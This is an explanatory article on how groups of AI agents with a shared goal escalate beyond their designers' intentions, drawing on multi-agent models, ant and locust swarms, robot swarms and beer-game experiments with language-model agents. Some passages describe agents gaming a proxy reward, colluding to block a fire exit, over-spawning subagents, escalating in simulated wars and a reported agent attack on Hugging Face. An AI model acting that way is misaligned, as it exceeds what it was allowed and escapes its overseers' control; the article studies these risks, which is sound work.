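# Unintended escalation among AI agents that share a goal

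## What a shared goal, a collective controller and escalation are

Unintended escalation among AI agents happens when a group of agents with a shared goal acts more forcefully, in larger numbers or more widely than its builders intended. In this field, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to serve an objective. It may steer a robot, or it may be a copy of a language model that can run commands and browse the web.

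Suppose a hospital's engineers train 100 delivery robots on a single score, the total number of parcels the whole fleet delivers. Two corridors lead from the depot to the wards. The short one takes two minutes, but traffic stops if more than 40 robots enter it. The long one takes three minutes and never fills. All 100 robots check the same traffic map at the same time, which shows both corridors empty, so they all take the short one and get stuck. Each robot's software worked as the engineers wrote it, but every parcel would have arrived within three minutes if 40 robots had taken the short corridor and 60 the long one.

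The stuck robots also have a habit of closing the gap ahead and nudging forward, because that usually worked in slow patches during training. Nudging wedges them tighter, which lengthens the delay and leads to more nudging. A few robots back out, find a fire exit and go through it, and others follow.

### What counts as escalation

Research on multi-agent systems has no settled measure of escalation inside a team. Here, the word means growth of a group's behaviour beyond what its designers intended, in intensity, participation or scope. Intensity is the strength of each action, such as how hard a robot pushes or how many requests a minute a software agent sends to a server. Participation is the number of agents that take part. Scope is the range of places, systems or kinds of action that the behaviour reaches. The fire exit was outside the scope the designers intended. An observer can measure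 all three, and each can increase without the others. The jam at nine o'clock involved only participation, with 100 robots in a space for 40, while the nudging raised intensity without adding robots.

Whether escalation is unintended depends on the intentions of the designers, the people who chose the goal, wrote the reward or the instructions, and set the limits. The agents' own aims do not settle the question, since every robot may be doing just what its training taught it. A swarm that does the damage its makers wanted has therefore not escalated in this sense.

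Designers rarely write down their intentions as numbers. Nobody at the hospital recorded that at most 40 robots should share a corridor. A useful substitute for a recorded intention is the independent baseline, which is what the same agents do when they cannot see or contact one another. If a robot nudges twice an hour alone and 200 times an hour in a group, being in the group has increased the nudging. The baseline doesn't show what anyone wanted, though, and a lone robot may already be misbehaving.

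### The formal model of a team

A shared goal is one objective that every agent in the group is rewarded for or instructed to pursue. The standard mathematical version is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines it for problems such as two robots that push one box and cannot communicate constantly. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the idea to theories of team decision-making from the 1950s.

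The model has these parts. At each step the world is in some state s, such as the positions of all robots and parcels. Each of the n agents picks an action, and the combination (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action. The state and the joint action together fix the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives a private observation, which usually shows only part of the state. It chooses its next action by a local policy, a rule that turns its own history of observations and actions into a choice. And the whole team receives one number, the reward R(s, a₁, …, aₙ). If Rₜ is the reward at step t, every agent's objective is to make the same quantity as large as possible:

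J = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over chance events, and the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers still use this form of the model. For example, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) sets out the same shared reward and discounted sum.

Several features of the model matter for escalation. The reward R depends on the joint action, so whether the short corridor is a good choice depends on what the other 99 robots do. But *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains that an agent in a Dec-POMDP knows only its own action. The agents also share a single reward, which leaves the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to it, known as credit assignment.

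In practice, R is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. The hospital wants parcels on the wards, passable corridors and patients who can sleep, but the score counts only parcels. A blocked fire exit doesn't lower the score, so training favours a fleet that blocks one if blocking it lets the fleet deliver more parcels.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that computing the best joint policy in advance, so that designers could inspect it for surprises, is intractable in general. Even with two agents, an exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the problem for one agent that sees the full state can be solved in polynomial time. By Amato's formula for the number of candidate policies, two possible actions, two possible observations and five steps give each agent about 4 billion policies, and a pair of agents about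 18 billion billion joint policies. Designers therefore rely on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and error on rewards that depend on their joint actions. This can produce a policy that scores well, but it doesn't give designers a list of what the team will do in a corridor it has never encountered.

Groups of language-model agents fit the Dec-POMDP model less well. They usually get their goal as a written instruction, and they often send one another messages, while agents in a basic Dec-POMDP cannot explicitly share information. The model can still apply if sending a message is treated as an action and receiving one as an observation, but the set of possible actions then becomes enormous.

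### Who chooses the actions

The same goal can sit on top of very different chains of command.

At one extreme, a single program reads every robot's sensors and picks all 100 moves. Amato calls this centralised training and execution. The program is a collective controller, meaning a single policy or program that chooses the actions or assignments of many agents at once. It can prevent the nine o'clock jam by sending 60 robots the long way round. But it scales poorly, because 100 robots choosing between two corridors have 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions, or about 10³⁰. And if the controller misreads the map, all 100 robots act on the same error.

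The usual compromise is to train centrally and act separately, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach for cooperative agents. During training, a component called a critic may receive the full state and every agent's actions, and its scores are used to improve each agent's policy. At run time the critic is removed and each robot has only its own observations, so the robots coordinate only through behaviour they learned in training. When the corridors differ from those in the simulator, no part of the system has information about the full state.

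Language-model systems often use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among subagents. The orchestrator is a looser sort of collective controller because it assigns the work but leaves individual actions to the subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one example. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and creates subagents that search in parallel. It then reads their findings and decides whether to create more. In early versions, agents launched 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted one another with updates. This is escalation by the definition above, mostly of participation, although the harm was financial, in the form of a large bill. Anthropic's engineers responded by writing effort limits into the prompts, such as one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple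 fact-finding. In the system Anthropic described, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked.

Finally, the agents may be peers with a common goal and no controller. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude model to work on a shared codebase "without active human intervention". Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of $20,000. Such peers can affect one another through the work itself, because each agent may work on code that another has changed.

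In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. They found that errors grew 17.2-fold in groups of independent agents and 4.4-fold in groups with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' output, of the extra work that coordination failures caused; groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The independent agents had no contact with one another, so they cannot have pushed one another to escalate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that nobody checked these agents' results before they were combined. An orchestrator may well contain mistakes of that sort, but the experiment did not test whether it contains escalation.

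### Emergence, feedback and gain

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines emergent behaviour as what a whole made of interacting parts does and none of the parts does when viewed individually. The report distinguishes this from accumulation, such as a hundred robots delivering 100 parcels. If the same robots deliver nothing because there are so many of them that they jam a corridor, the jam is emergent, since no robot could cause it alone. Calling a behaviour emergent does not explain it, so an explanation has to identify the particular mechanisms that produce it.

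Positive feedback is the most important of these. It is a loop in which an action makes more of the same action likely, as nudging led to nudging. Its strength has a simple measure, the gain: the size of a response divided by the size of the disturbance that caused it. If x(t) is the amount of some behaviour at step t and g is the gain around the loop, then

x(t+1) = g x(t)

If every 10 robots nudging in one minute lead to 12 nudging in the next, the gain g is 1.2. One nudging robot then becomes about six after ten minutes and about 95 after 25. If g is 0.8, the same disturbance shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten minutes. A disturbance grows when the gain is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The rule describes only the early part of the process, because the hospital has a limited number of robots.

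Gain is a property of the whole loop, so testing one agent will not reveal it. Suppose each nudge has a 5% chance of setting off a nudge from each robot within reach. With 10 robots in reach, the gain is 0.5 and disturbances die away. With 30 identical robots in reach, the gain is 1.5 and disturbances can grow.

Language-model agents show signs of such loops. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) reports that claims which draw early engagement from other agents later attract disproportionately more, and that the effect is stronger in larger systems. The paper describes this pattern only as "consistent with" reinforcement, which is appropriate because good arguments would also attract early attention and keep it. In a cascade, later agents follow earlier agents' choices instead of their own judgement, and counting replies does not show that this happened.

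Agents can also go wrong together without influencing one another. Correlated errors are mistakes that many agents make at once because they share a model, a context or a controller. The jam at nine o'clock was a correlated error, since 100 robots drew the same conclusion from the same map, while the nudging afterwards was feedback. The independent baseline can be used to distinguish the two, because robots that cannot sense one another would still all pick the short corridor but would have no neighbours' delays to react to. Varied maps or a little randomness would reduce the jam, while the remedy for the nudging is a weaker response to delay.

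### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents whose goals partly differ. More exactly, it is any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wanted, such as when pricing programs keep petrol prices high.

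Some failures of teams with a shared goal are miscoordination. The hospital jam is one, since the robots did badly by their own score. Another comes from an experiment that Hammond and colleagues ran on two driving models, one trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance and the other on Indian rules, which have drivers pull over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experimenters deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, so the failure rate is little guide to real traffic, but the result does show that agents with a shared goal can still fail to coordinate.

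Escalation, however, is a process that can involve all of these failures. Conflict arises when agents that share a goal also have partly different objectives. An engineer may add a bonus for each robot's own deliveries to make the training signal clearer, and an orchestrator necessarily gives its subagents different parts of the job. If two subagents need the same server, each may respond to the other's requests by making more of its own.

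Collusion is the more worrying route. Hammond and colleagues extend the term to agents with complementary interests that are "jointly misaligned", meaning that they work together well at something their designers would reject. For example, one robot in a delivery fleet might learn to hold the fire exit open so that the others can drive through, which increases deliveries. A large group of OpenAI agents also cooperated in an effective but unwanted way when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

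Miscoordination lowers the score, so the designers notice it and further training tends to correct it. Joint misalignment can raise the score, so designers who watch only the score may miss it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents become more capable, and warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. If they are right, joint misalignment will remain a problem after miscoordination has faded.

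Escalation between rivals is different from escalation among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models in the study showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider assistants that serve different users, where competitive pressure may push whole systems towards aggressive behaviour. The arithmetic of gain applies to rivals too, but a rival escalates because it stands to lose if the other side gets ahead, and treaties or credible promises can change that calculation. The robots in the corridor have no conflict to settle, because every parcel counts equally for all of them.

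## How simple rules produce extreme behaviour in swarms

Ants in a colony, like AI agents that share a goal, have no conflict to settle. They collect food for a single nest, no ant directs the others, and biologists can describe much of what a worker does on a trail with one equation. Swarms are therefore a good test of whether simple reactions alone can carry a group to an extreme that none of its members aims at. Ants do not strictly escalate in the sense used here, because nobody designed the colony and so there are no designers' intentions to exceed. But the same feedback can arise among robots and programs that people design.

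### Marks left in the environment

Termites build pillars and arches without a plan. *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) recounts what the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé saw when he studied them in the 1940s and 1950s. The termites first drop pellets of earth at random. Where enough pellets land close together, the heap stimulates passing termites to add more, and a pillar grows. Grassé called this stigmergy, meaning coordination through marks that agents leave in their surroundings and that other agents later respond to. A termite has to visit the heap to react to it, but the termites never need to meet.

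Ants leave a chemical called pheromone on the ground as they walk between food and nest. Other ants tend to follow the path where the pheromone is strongest and add their own, which makes the path more attractive to the next ant. Evaporation limits this positive feedback.

In 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues tested the loop by connecting a nest of Argentine ants to a food source with a bridge that had two branches of equal length, then counting the ants on each branch. At first the ants used both about equally, but in a typical trial one branch carried most of the traffic within half an hour. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006) report in *Ant Colony Optimization* that over repeated trials each branch became the busier one about half the time, as expected if the outcome depends on chance.

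Deneubourg's group described the choice with a formula. If A ants have already crossed by one branch and B ants by the other, the next ant takes the first branch with probability

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

The constant k sets how much marking it takes before the ants' choices stop being nearly random, and the exponent n sets how sharply they favour the busier branch. When n is 1 they respond in proportion, and when n is higher they respond disproportionately to a small lead. Simulations matched the real ants when k was about 20 and n about 2. The formula leaves out evaporation, which is reasonable for a trial that lasts about an hour.

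If the first 10 ants all happen to take branch A, the next ant takes it with probability 30² / (30² + 20²) = 900 / 1,300 ≈ 0.69. After 60 passages on A and 20 on B, the probability is 80² / (80² + 40²) = 6,400 / 8,000 = 0.80. The last column below shows the same cases for ants that respond in proportion.

| Earlier passages on A and B | A's share so far | P(A) with n = 2 | P(A) with n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
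| 1 and 0 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 10 and 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 60 and 20 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 300 and 100 | 75% | 0.88 | 0.73 |

After 10 passages to none, all the past traffic is on A, but the next ant chooses A only 69% of the time, so A's share will probably fall. After 60 to 20, A has had 75% of the traffic and now attracts 80% of the ants, so its share will probably rise. The gain shows where the change comes. In this case it is the next ant's tilt towards A (how far P(A) is above one half) divided by the tilt of the past traffic (how far A's share is above one half). For a small lead after m passages in all, the formula gives

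gain ≈ n·m / (m + 2k)

With n = 2 and k = 20, the gain is 0.4 after 10 passages, reaches 1 after 40 and approaches 2 as traffic builds up. The first few ants therefore choose almost at random. By the time 40 have crossed, chance has usually given one branch a small lead, which then tends to grow. With n = 1, the gain never quite reaches 1, and about two in three trials would end with each branch carrying between 42% and 58% of the traffic.

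This feedback often helps the colony. When one branch is shorter, the ants that take it get back first, so it collects pheromone earlier and the colony usually settles on it. But the trail reflects which path got busy early, which isn't always the better one. Ralph Beckers and colleagues found in 1990 that colonies of three trail-laying species kept to a weak sugar solution if they had discovered it before a stronger one. Programs that imitate ants to solve routing problems have the same weakness, which Dorigo and colleagues call premature convergence. A mediocre route gets so much reinforcement early on, by chance, that the program stops exploring others.

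Physical crowding can overcome the attraction of a busy trail. *Collective decisions in ants when foraging under crowded conditions* reports experiments in which black garden ants had to choose between a narrow and a wide branch. In heavy traffic, they always settled on the wide one, even when it was longer. A similar response to crowding could have helped the delivery robots that jammed in the hospital's short corridor.

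### Mild individuals and a one-sided group

Individual Argentine ants respond mildly to differences in pheromone, so the exponent of 2 doesn't show that each ant overreacts to a slightly stronger scent. In *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) tracked ants exploring an empty arena and collected about 600,000 measurements of their movement. An ant turned towards the side with more pheromone, by an angle proportional to the difference between the two sides divided by their sum. Even with all the pheromone on one side, the average turn was only about 35 degrees.

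Stronger pheromone did not make the ants walk faster. Ants also don't seem to mark a busy trail more heavily, though there is less evidence for this. Perna and colleagues cite one experiment on a narrow bridge in which 31% of the ants heading for food left marks after 10 minutes and 26% did so after 20.

The colony responds disproportionately because these small turns add up. An ant approaching a fork leans slightly towards the stronger branch and also wanders at random. Over a long approach the lean accumulates while the random steps partly cancel out, so even a slight lean can determine which side of the fork most ants reach. When Perna and colleagues gave the proportional rule to simulated ants on a bridge, about 70% of them ended up on one branch. That figure isn't directly comparable with results from real bridges, because real ants also follow edges, but the simulation shows that a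 group can favour one side even when its members respond only in proportion.

Of intensity, participation and scope, only participation grows here, because more and more ants take the same branch while each ant walks and marks its path much as before. An engineer who tested a single ant would record a weak, sensible reaction to pheromone and see no sign that the colony was about to abandon the other branch.

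### The ant mill

Army ants are almost blind and hunt in columns, following the pheromone of the ants ahead. If the front of a column runs into its own trail and follows it, the column becomes a ring, which entomologists call an ant mill. Each lap adds more pheromone to the ring. The ants can't tell that the trail leads nowhere, because each stretch smells like any other well-used path.

The American naturalist William Beebe found an ant mill in British Guiana, now Guyana. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) gives its circumference as 365 metres and quotes his description of a strong column, six lines wide in many places. Most of the ants carried eggs or larvae, which Beebe took as a sign that the colony was moving to a new home.

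Ants sometimes escape a mill, so Futility Closet's claim that they march until they die of exhaustion is too strong as a general rule. Frédéric Delsuc's *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History* (2003) reports that Beebe's mill turned for two days, leaving a growing number of dead along the route, until a few workers strayed from the ring and the rest marched off into the forest. The escape worked by the same mechanism as the trap, since ants that leave the ring also lay a trail that others can follow.

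The best-known scientific analysis is *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, by the animal psychologist Theodore Schneirla (1944). Schneirla described a smaller mill on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, in which most of the ants died. He thought it had begun when heavy rain cut a group of workers off from the rest of the raid. He compared it with a mill in a laboratory, caterpillars that follow one another in circles, and schools of fish. Too few cases have been recorded to say how often mills form in the wild, and the account of how they start is a reconstruction. There is much less doubt that ants keep a mill going by following one another.

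The rules that produce a mill work well most of the time. Couzin and Franks (2002), in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, studied an army ant whose colonies have up to 200,000 foragers and bring in more than 3,000 prey items an hour. They found that the movement rules of individual ants sort the traffic into lanes, which keeps congestion low. Anyone assessing these ants on an ordinary trail would have seen a very efficient team. A mill can form without a fault in any ant if the trail closes into a loop. A fleet of machines that performs well on ordinary routes could fail similarly in a layout that its designers never tried.

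### Density thresholds

Trails build up gradually, but a group can also change abruptly when it becomes crowded. The standard model of this has no marks in it at all. Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published it in 1995, and it consists of N particles that all move at the same constant speed across a flat surface. At each time step, every particle takes the average heading of all the particles within a distance r, itself included, and adds a random error:

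θᵢ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθᵢ

Here θᵢ is the heading of particle i, ⟨θ⟩ᵣ is the local average heading, and Δθᵢ is a random angle between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the amount of noise. For example, a particle heading at 40° whose two neighbours head at 0° and 20° turns to 20° plus the random angle. The particle then moves one step forward and the process repeats.

To measure how well the group is aligned, Vicsek and colleagues added up all the velocities as arrows and divided the length of the result by its largest possible value:

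φ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N·v)

If all the particles move in the same direction, φ is 1. If 100 particles move in random directions, their headings nearly cancel out and φ is around 0.1.

With few particles or a lot of noise, φ stays low. But if the noise is moderate and the density rises past a certain point, φ climbs steeply and almost the whole group moves in one direction. The rule contains no preferred direction, so chance determines it, as it determines the branch on the bridge. Density matters because a lone particle has no neighbours to average with, so its errors accumulate until its original heading is lost. Averaging with many neighbours corrects a particle's heading at every step, and particles that head the same way stay close together, so the correction continues.

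The nudging robots in the hospital have the same kind of threshold, because their gain exceeds 1 when more than 20 robots are within range. If a robot reacts to others within two metres, an area of about 12.6 square metres, the threshold is about 1.6 robots per square metre.

Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues (2006), in *From disorder to order in marching locusts*, looked for such a threshold in young desert locusts, which march in bands before they can fly. They put different numbers of locusts into a ring-shaped arena 80 centimetres across and tracked them for eight hours. With 2 to 7 locusts, or up to about 17 per square metre, the insects seldom aligned, and took a long time when they did. With 10 to 25, or about 25 to 62 per square metre, they marched together for long periods, but occasionally the whole group suddenly reversed. With 30 or more, or at least about 74 per square metre, they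 quickly settled on one direction round the ring and kept to it until the experiment ended.

The reversals at intermediate densities show that an aligned group can still be unstable. Nothing outside the group caused them. An observer who watched for an hour might have seen only steady marching.

The threshold also depends on the insects' condition. Locusts on a low-protein diet react to one another more strongly and begin to march together at lower densities, apparently because they are more inclined to eat one another. *Collective behavior in locust swarms*, from the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, notes that these bands only appear to be cooperative. A locust keeps moving because it risks a bite from behind if it stops. The threshold appears even though the locusts have no shared goal. Giving agents a common objective therefore doesn't protect against this kind of feedback, although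 it doesn't cause it either.

Biologists now dispute whether locusts follow anything like Vicsek's rule. In *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues (2025) report experiments in the field, in the laboratory and in virtual reality, and conclude that locusts do not explicitly align with their neighbours. They propose that a locust's nervous system represents the directions in which it sees other locusts and settles on one of them. Their findings are strong evidence against the Vicsek model as an account of locusts. The measurements of Buhl and colleagues still hold, but a threshold alone reveals little about the rule individuals follow, since quite different individual behaviour can produce similar group behaviour.

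### Swarms of robots

Researchers write the rule that each robot in a swarm follows, so they can be certain that nobody programmed the group result into any one machine. With animals, they have to infer the rule from the behaviour.

*From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, 1994) describes an experiment in stigmergy, in which robots responded to changes that they or other robots had made to their surroundings. Between one and five robots were released into an arena scattered with 81 small pucks. Each robot drove straight ahead, pushing along any pucks it ran into. When it felt the resistance of three or more pucks, it backed away from them and set out in a random new direction. It also turned away from walls and other robots. The program contained nothing about piles, and the robots did not communicate. Yet they gathered the pucks into a single pile. Robots swept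 up stray pucks and left them wherever they struck a heap, so large heaps grew at the expense of small ones.

The experimenters wanted a pile, but its position was up to chance, and the same robots would have built it just as readily in front of a fire exit. The work got faster as the team grew from one robot to three, then slowed with four and five because the robots got in one another's way and sometimes broke up existing heaps.

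Garnier, Combe and colleagues used robots to test an explanation of how ants behave at forks. Ants in a network of galleries tend to take the branch that bends least from their current direction. Together with pheromone, this preference makes the colony more likely to find the shortest route to food. The robots could not judge angles. They laid and followed trails of light, avoided obstacles and otherwise wandered. Individually, they still showed the same preference as ants, because of the shape of the corridors and the way a moving body meets a wall. As a group, they were more likely to settle on one path when the forks were asymmetrical.

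That result shows that reading a swarm's program is not always enough to predict its behaviour. Part of the cause was the layout of the network, and the same robots running the same software would have behaved differently if the forks had been symmetrical. Both experiments used small, slow machines in simple arenas, and neither involved harm or a loss of control by the designers. They show that local rules can produce unprogrammed group behaviour in real hardware, but not that such behaviour is usually dangerous.

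### From fixed rules to learning agents

Stigmergy applies most directly to AI agents. Software agents that share files, like the 16 copies of Claude that wrote a compiler, leave marks for one another whether or not they exchange messages. If one agent puts a questionable workaround into shared code, a second may copy it because it is already there, and a third then finds two examples to imitate. The number of earlier uses plays the role of the pheromone. As on the bridge, whether the loop runs away depends on how much each use raises the chance of another. A similar loop may also explain why some claims attract ever more replies among language models.

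Any agents whose reactions depend on how many others are doing something also need to be tested as a group, however clever each one is.

The figures of forty crossings and 74 locusts per square metre come from particular animals in particular apparatus, and do not apply to AI agents. The limits of an insect's senses do not apply either. An ant responds to pheromone only about a centimetre in front of it, so information about a change moves along the trail at walking pace. A program can read a whole log at once, and a thousand programs can read it in the same second. A feedback loop that takes ants half an hour could therefore finish among AI agents before a human operator notices it.

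Swarm models also rely on their members making independent errors. In the Vicsek model, each particle has its own random error, and averaging over neighbours cancels much of it. If every particle received the same error at each step, averaging would remove none of it. An aligned flock would stay aligned, with φ close to 1, while it drifted off course. Copies of one language model may be closer to this flock, because their errors tend to be correlated. If so, high agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

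The largest difference is that learning agents do not have a fixed rule. The values of k and n in an ant colony stay much the same over an afternoon, whereas training can make an agent respond more or less strongly to the others, whichever earns more reward. Agents that model their teammates can also act on what they expect them to do. A delivery robot that foresees a rush for the short corridor can take the long one. If all 100 robots foresee it and reason alike, they all take the long corridor, leaving the short one empty. The parcels arrive only a minute late, but the robots have still overreacted, in a way that an ant following the strongest trail could not.

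## How agents amplify disturbances by reacting to one another

When delivery robots all avoid the short corridor because of a forecast, they overreact only once. The overreaction can be much worse when agents react to one another's reactions, because each agent adds its own overreaction to those it receives. Management students have learned this since the 1960s from a board game that simulates a beer supply chain.

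### The beer game

The beer distribution game, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts four players in a line. A retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, each player decides how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. The players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs $1. The players share the goal of minimising their total costs.

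The standard study is Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), which became a journal article in 1989. It covers 11 games played by 44 students and executives. Each player put $1 into a pot for the team with the lowest total cost. Customers bought four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week until the end. That step was the only outside disturbance, yet orders rose and fell in large waves that grew towards the factory. The table gives averages over the 11 games. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

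| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak orders (cases a week) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |

Customers raised their orders by 4 cases and the factory raised its own by 28, a gain of 7 over the whole chain. The average team's costs came to $2,028. Nobody can calculate the true optimum for this game, so Sterman used simulation to find the best settings for a simple ordering rule that relied only on information the players had. With those settings, costs came to $204, so the teams could have cut their costs to about a tenth without communicating. If anything, $2,028 understates the average cost, because Sterman had to discard most of his 48 games for bookkeeping errors, and the teams in those games tended to do slightly worse.

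To find out what went wrong, Sterman fitted the same rule to each player's actual orders:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − S − βP)

Here S is the player's stock minus any backlog, S′ is the target, and P is the beer the player has ordered but not yet received. The number α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of P the player takes into account. The best settings in Sterman's search had α and β both equal to 1. The players' average β was 0.34, so they ignored about two-thirds of the beer already on its way. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes, because the first hasn't come and he is still hungry. An orchestrator could make the same mistake if it starts more subagents because no results have come back, without counting those already at work.

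Two of the factories illustrate the effect of β. The player running one of them corrected 65% of the shortfall every week and ignored the beer in production. Brewing took three weeks, so the player ordered most of the missing beer three times over. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, a gain of about 2.9. Its surplus stock later reached 69 cases. The other factory's distributor placed even larger orders, peaking at 50 cases, but the factory's player counted all the beer in production. The gain was 0.85, so this factory damped the disturbance.

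After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed customers for swings their own team had produced, and some refused to believe the real figures. A player who blames customers will try to forecast demand better, which does little good while the player still ignores beer on order. Experience may help more than Sterman expected, however. In two experiments with the game, Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly with practice.

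### How much a sensible rule amplifies

Orders swing more widely further up the supply chain even if nobody forgets the beer already on order. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) derived a lower limit for this growth, known as the bullwhip effect, in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. In their model, each stage forecasts demand by averaging it over the last p periods, and a delivery takes L periods to arrive. Every period, the stage orders enough to bring its stock, including what is already on the way, up to L times the forecast.

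Suppose L is 2, p is 5, and customers buy five cases more than usual in one week. The retailer's forecast rises by one case and the target by two. The retailer therefore orders seven extra cases, five to replace what customers bought and two to reach the new target. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by two, and the retailer orders two cases fewer than usual. If D is demand and q is the order, then

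q(t) = (1 + L/p)·D(t−1) − (L/p)·D(t−p−1)

When demand in one period is independent of demand in the others, squaring the two coefficients and adding them gives the ratio of the variances:

Var(q) / Var(D) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For L = 2 and p = 5 this is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12. The ratio is exact if the target is L times the forecast. It is a lower limit if the stage also holds extra stock that depends on its recent forecasting errors. The model unrealistically lets a stage return surplus beer for free, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this made little difference. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) later derived the formula as an equality in a slightly different way.

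*The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, extends the same model to any number of stages. If only the retailer sees what customers buy, each further stage has to forecast from the orders of the stage below, which amplifies the variance again. After four stages, the variance of orders is at least 2.12⁴, or about 20.2, times that of customer demand. If all the stages see customer demand, they can use the same forecast. The formula for one stage then applies to the whole chain, with L replaced by the sum of the delays up to that stage. For four stages the sum is 8, and the ratio is 1 + 16/5 + 128/25 = 9.32.

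| Variance of orders, as a multiple of the variance of customer demand | Demand data not shared | Demand data shared |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.32 |

Sharing the data more than halves the variance at the factory, but leaves it at nine times the variance in customer demand. The remaining amplification occurs because every stage still changes its target when the forecast is revised, and the delay multiplies that change. A fixed target would eliminate the amplification, but the chain would then fail to adjust if customers really did start buying more.

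Averaging demand over more periods can reduce amplification more than sharing data does. If every stage averages over ten periods instead of five, the ratio at the factory falls to about 4.8 even without shared data, but the stages respond more slowly to real changes in demand.

People amplify swings in demand even when they have no reason to forecast it. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how customer demand was distributed, so a single busy week gave them no new information about future demand. Orders still varied more further up the supply chain. They also tested sharing inventory data, which reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, according to the summary in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025). Both the model and the human experiments support the conclusion that shared information reduces amplification without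 removing it.

### Language-model agents in the beer game

Language models play the game better than students on average, but their results are erratic. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four roles to a separate agent, with the lowest total cost as their common goal. Without special preparation, teams using Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, incurred costs 77% lower than student teams did. Teams using GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33% lower. But over 30 identical games, the GPT-5 mini teams' costs averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in the worst game.

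Long and colleagues then removed the outside disturbance. Customers bought four cases every week in every game, and all the agents were copies of Qwen-3 4B with the same prompts. The retailer's orders varied only a little from one game to the next, but the other agents' orders varied more, especially the distributor's and factory's, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. In this experiment, the agents created the disturbances that they then amplified. Language models choose their output partly at random, so two copies can respond differently to the same situation. One odd order changes the next agent's stock and backlog, which changes its later orders, and so on up the chain.

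The variation between games stayed substantial even when Long and colleagues had the model answer each ordering question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, which should have cancelled independent errors. They conclude that the models share systematic faults, such as overreacting to a backlog or neglecting beer in transit, so a single agent's errors are correlated and extra samples mostly repeat them.

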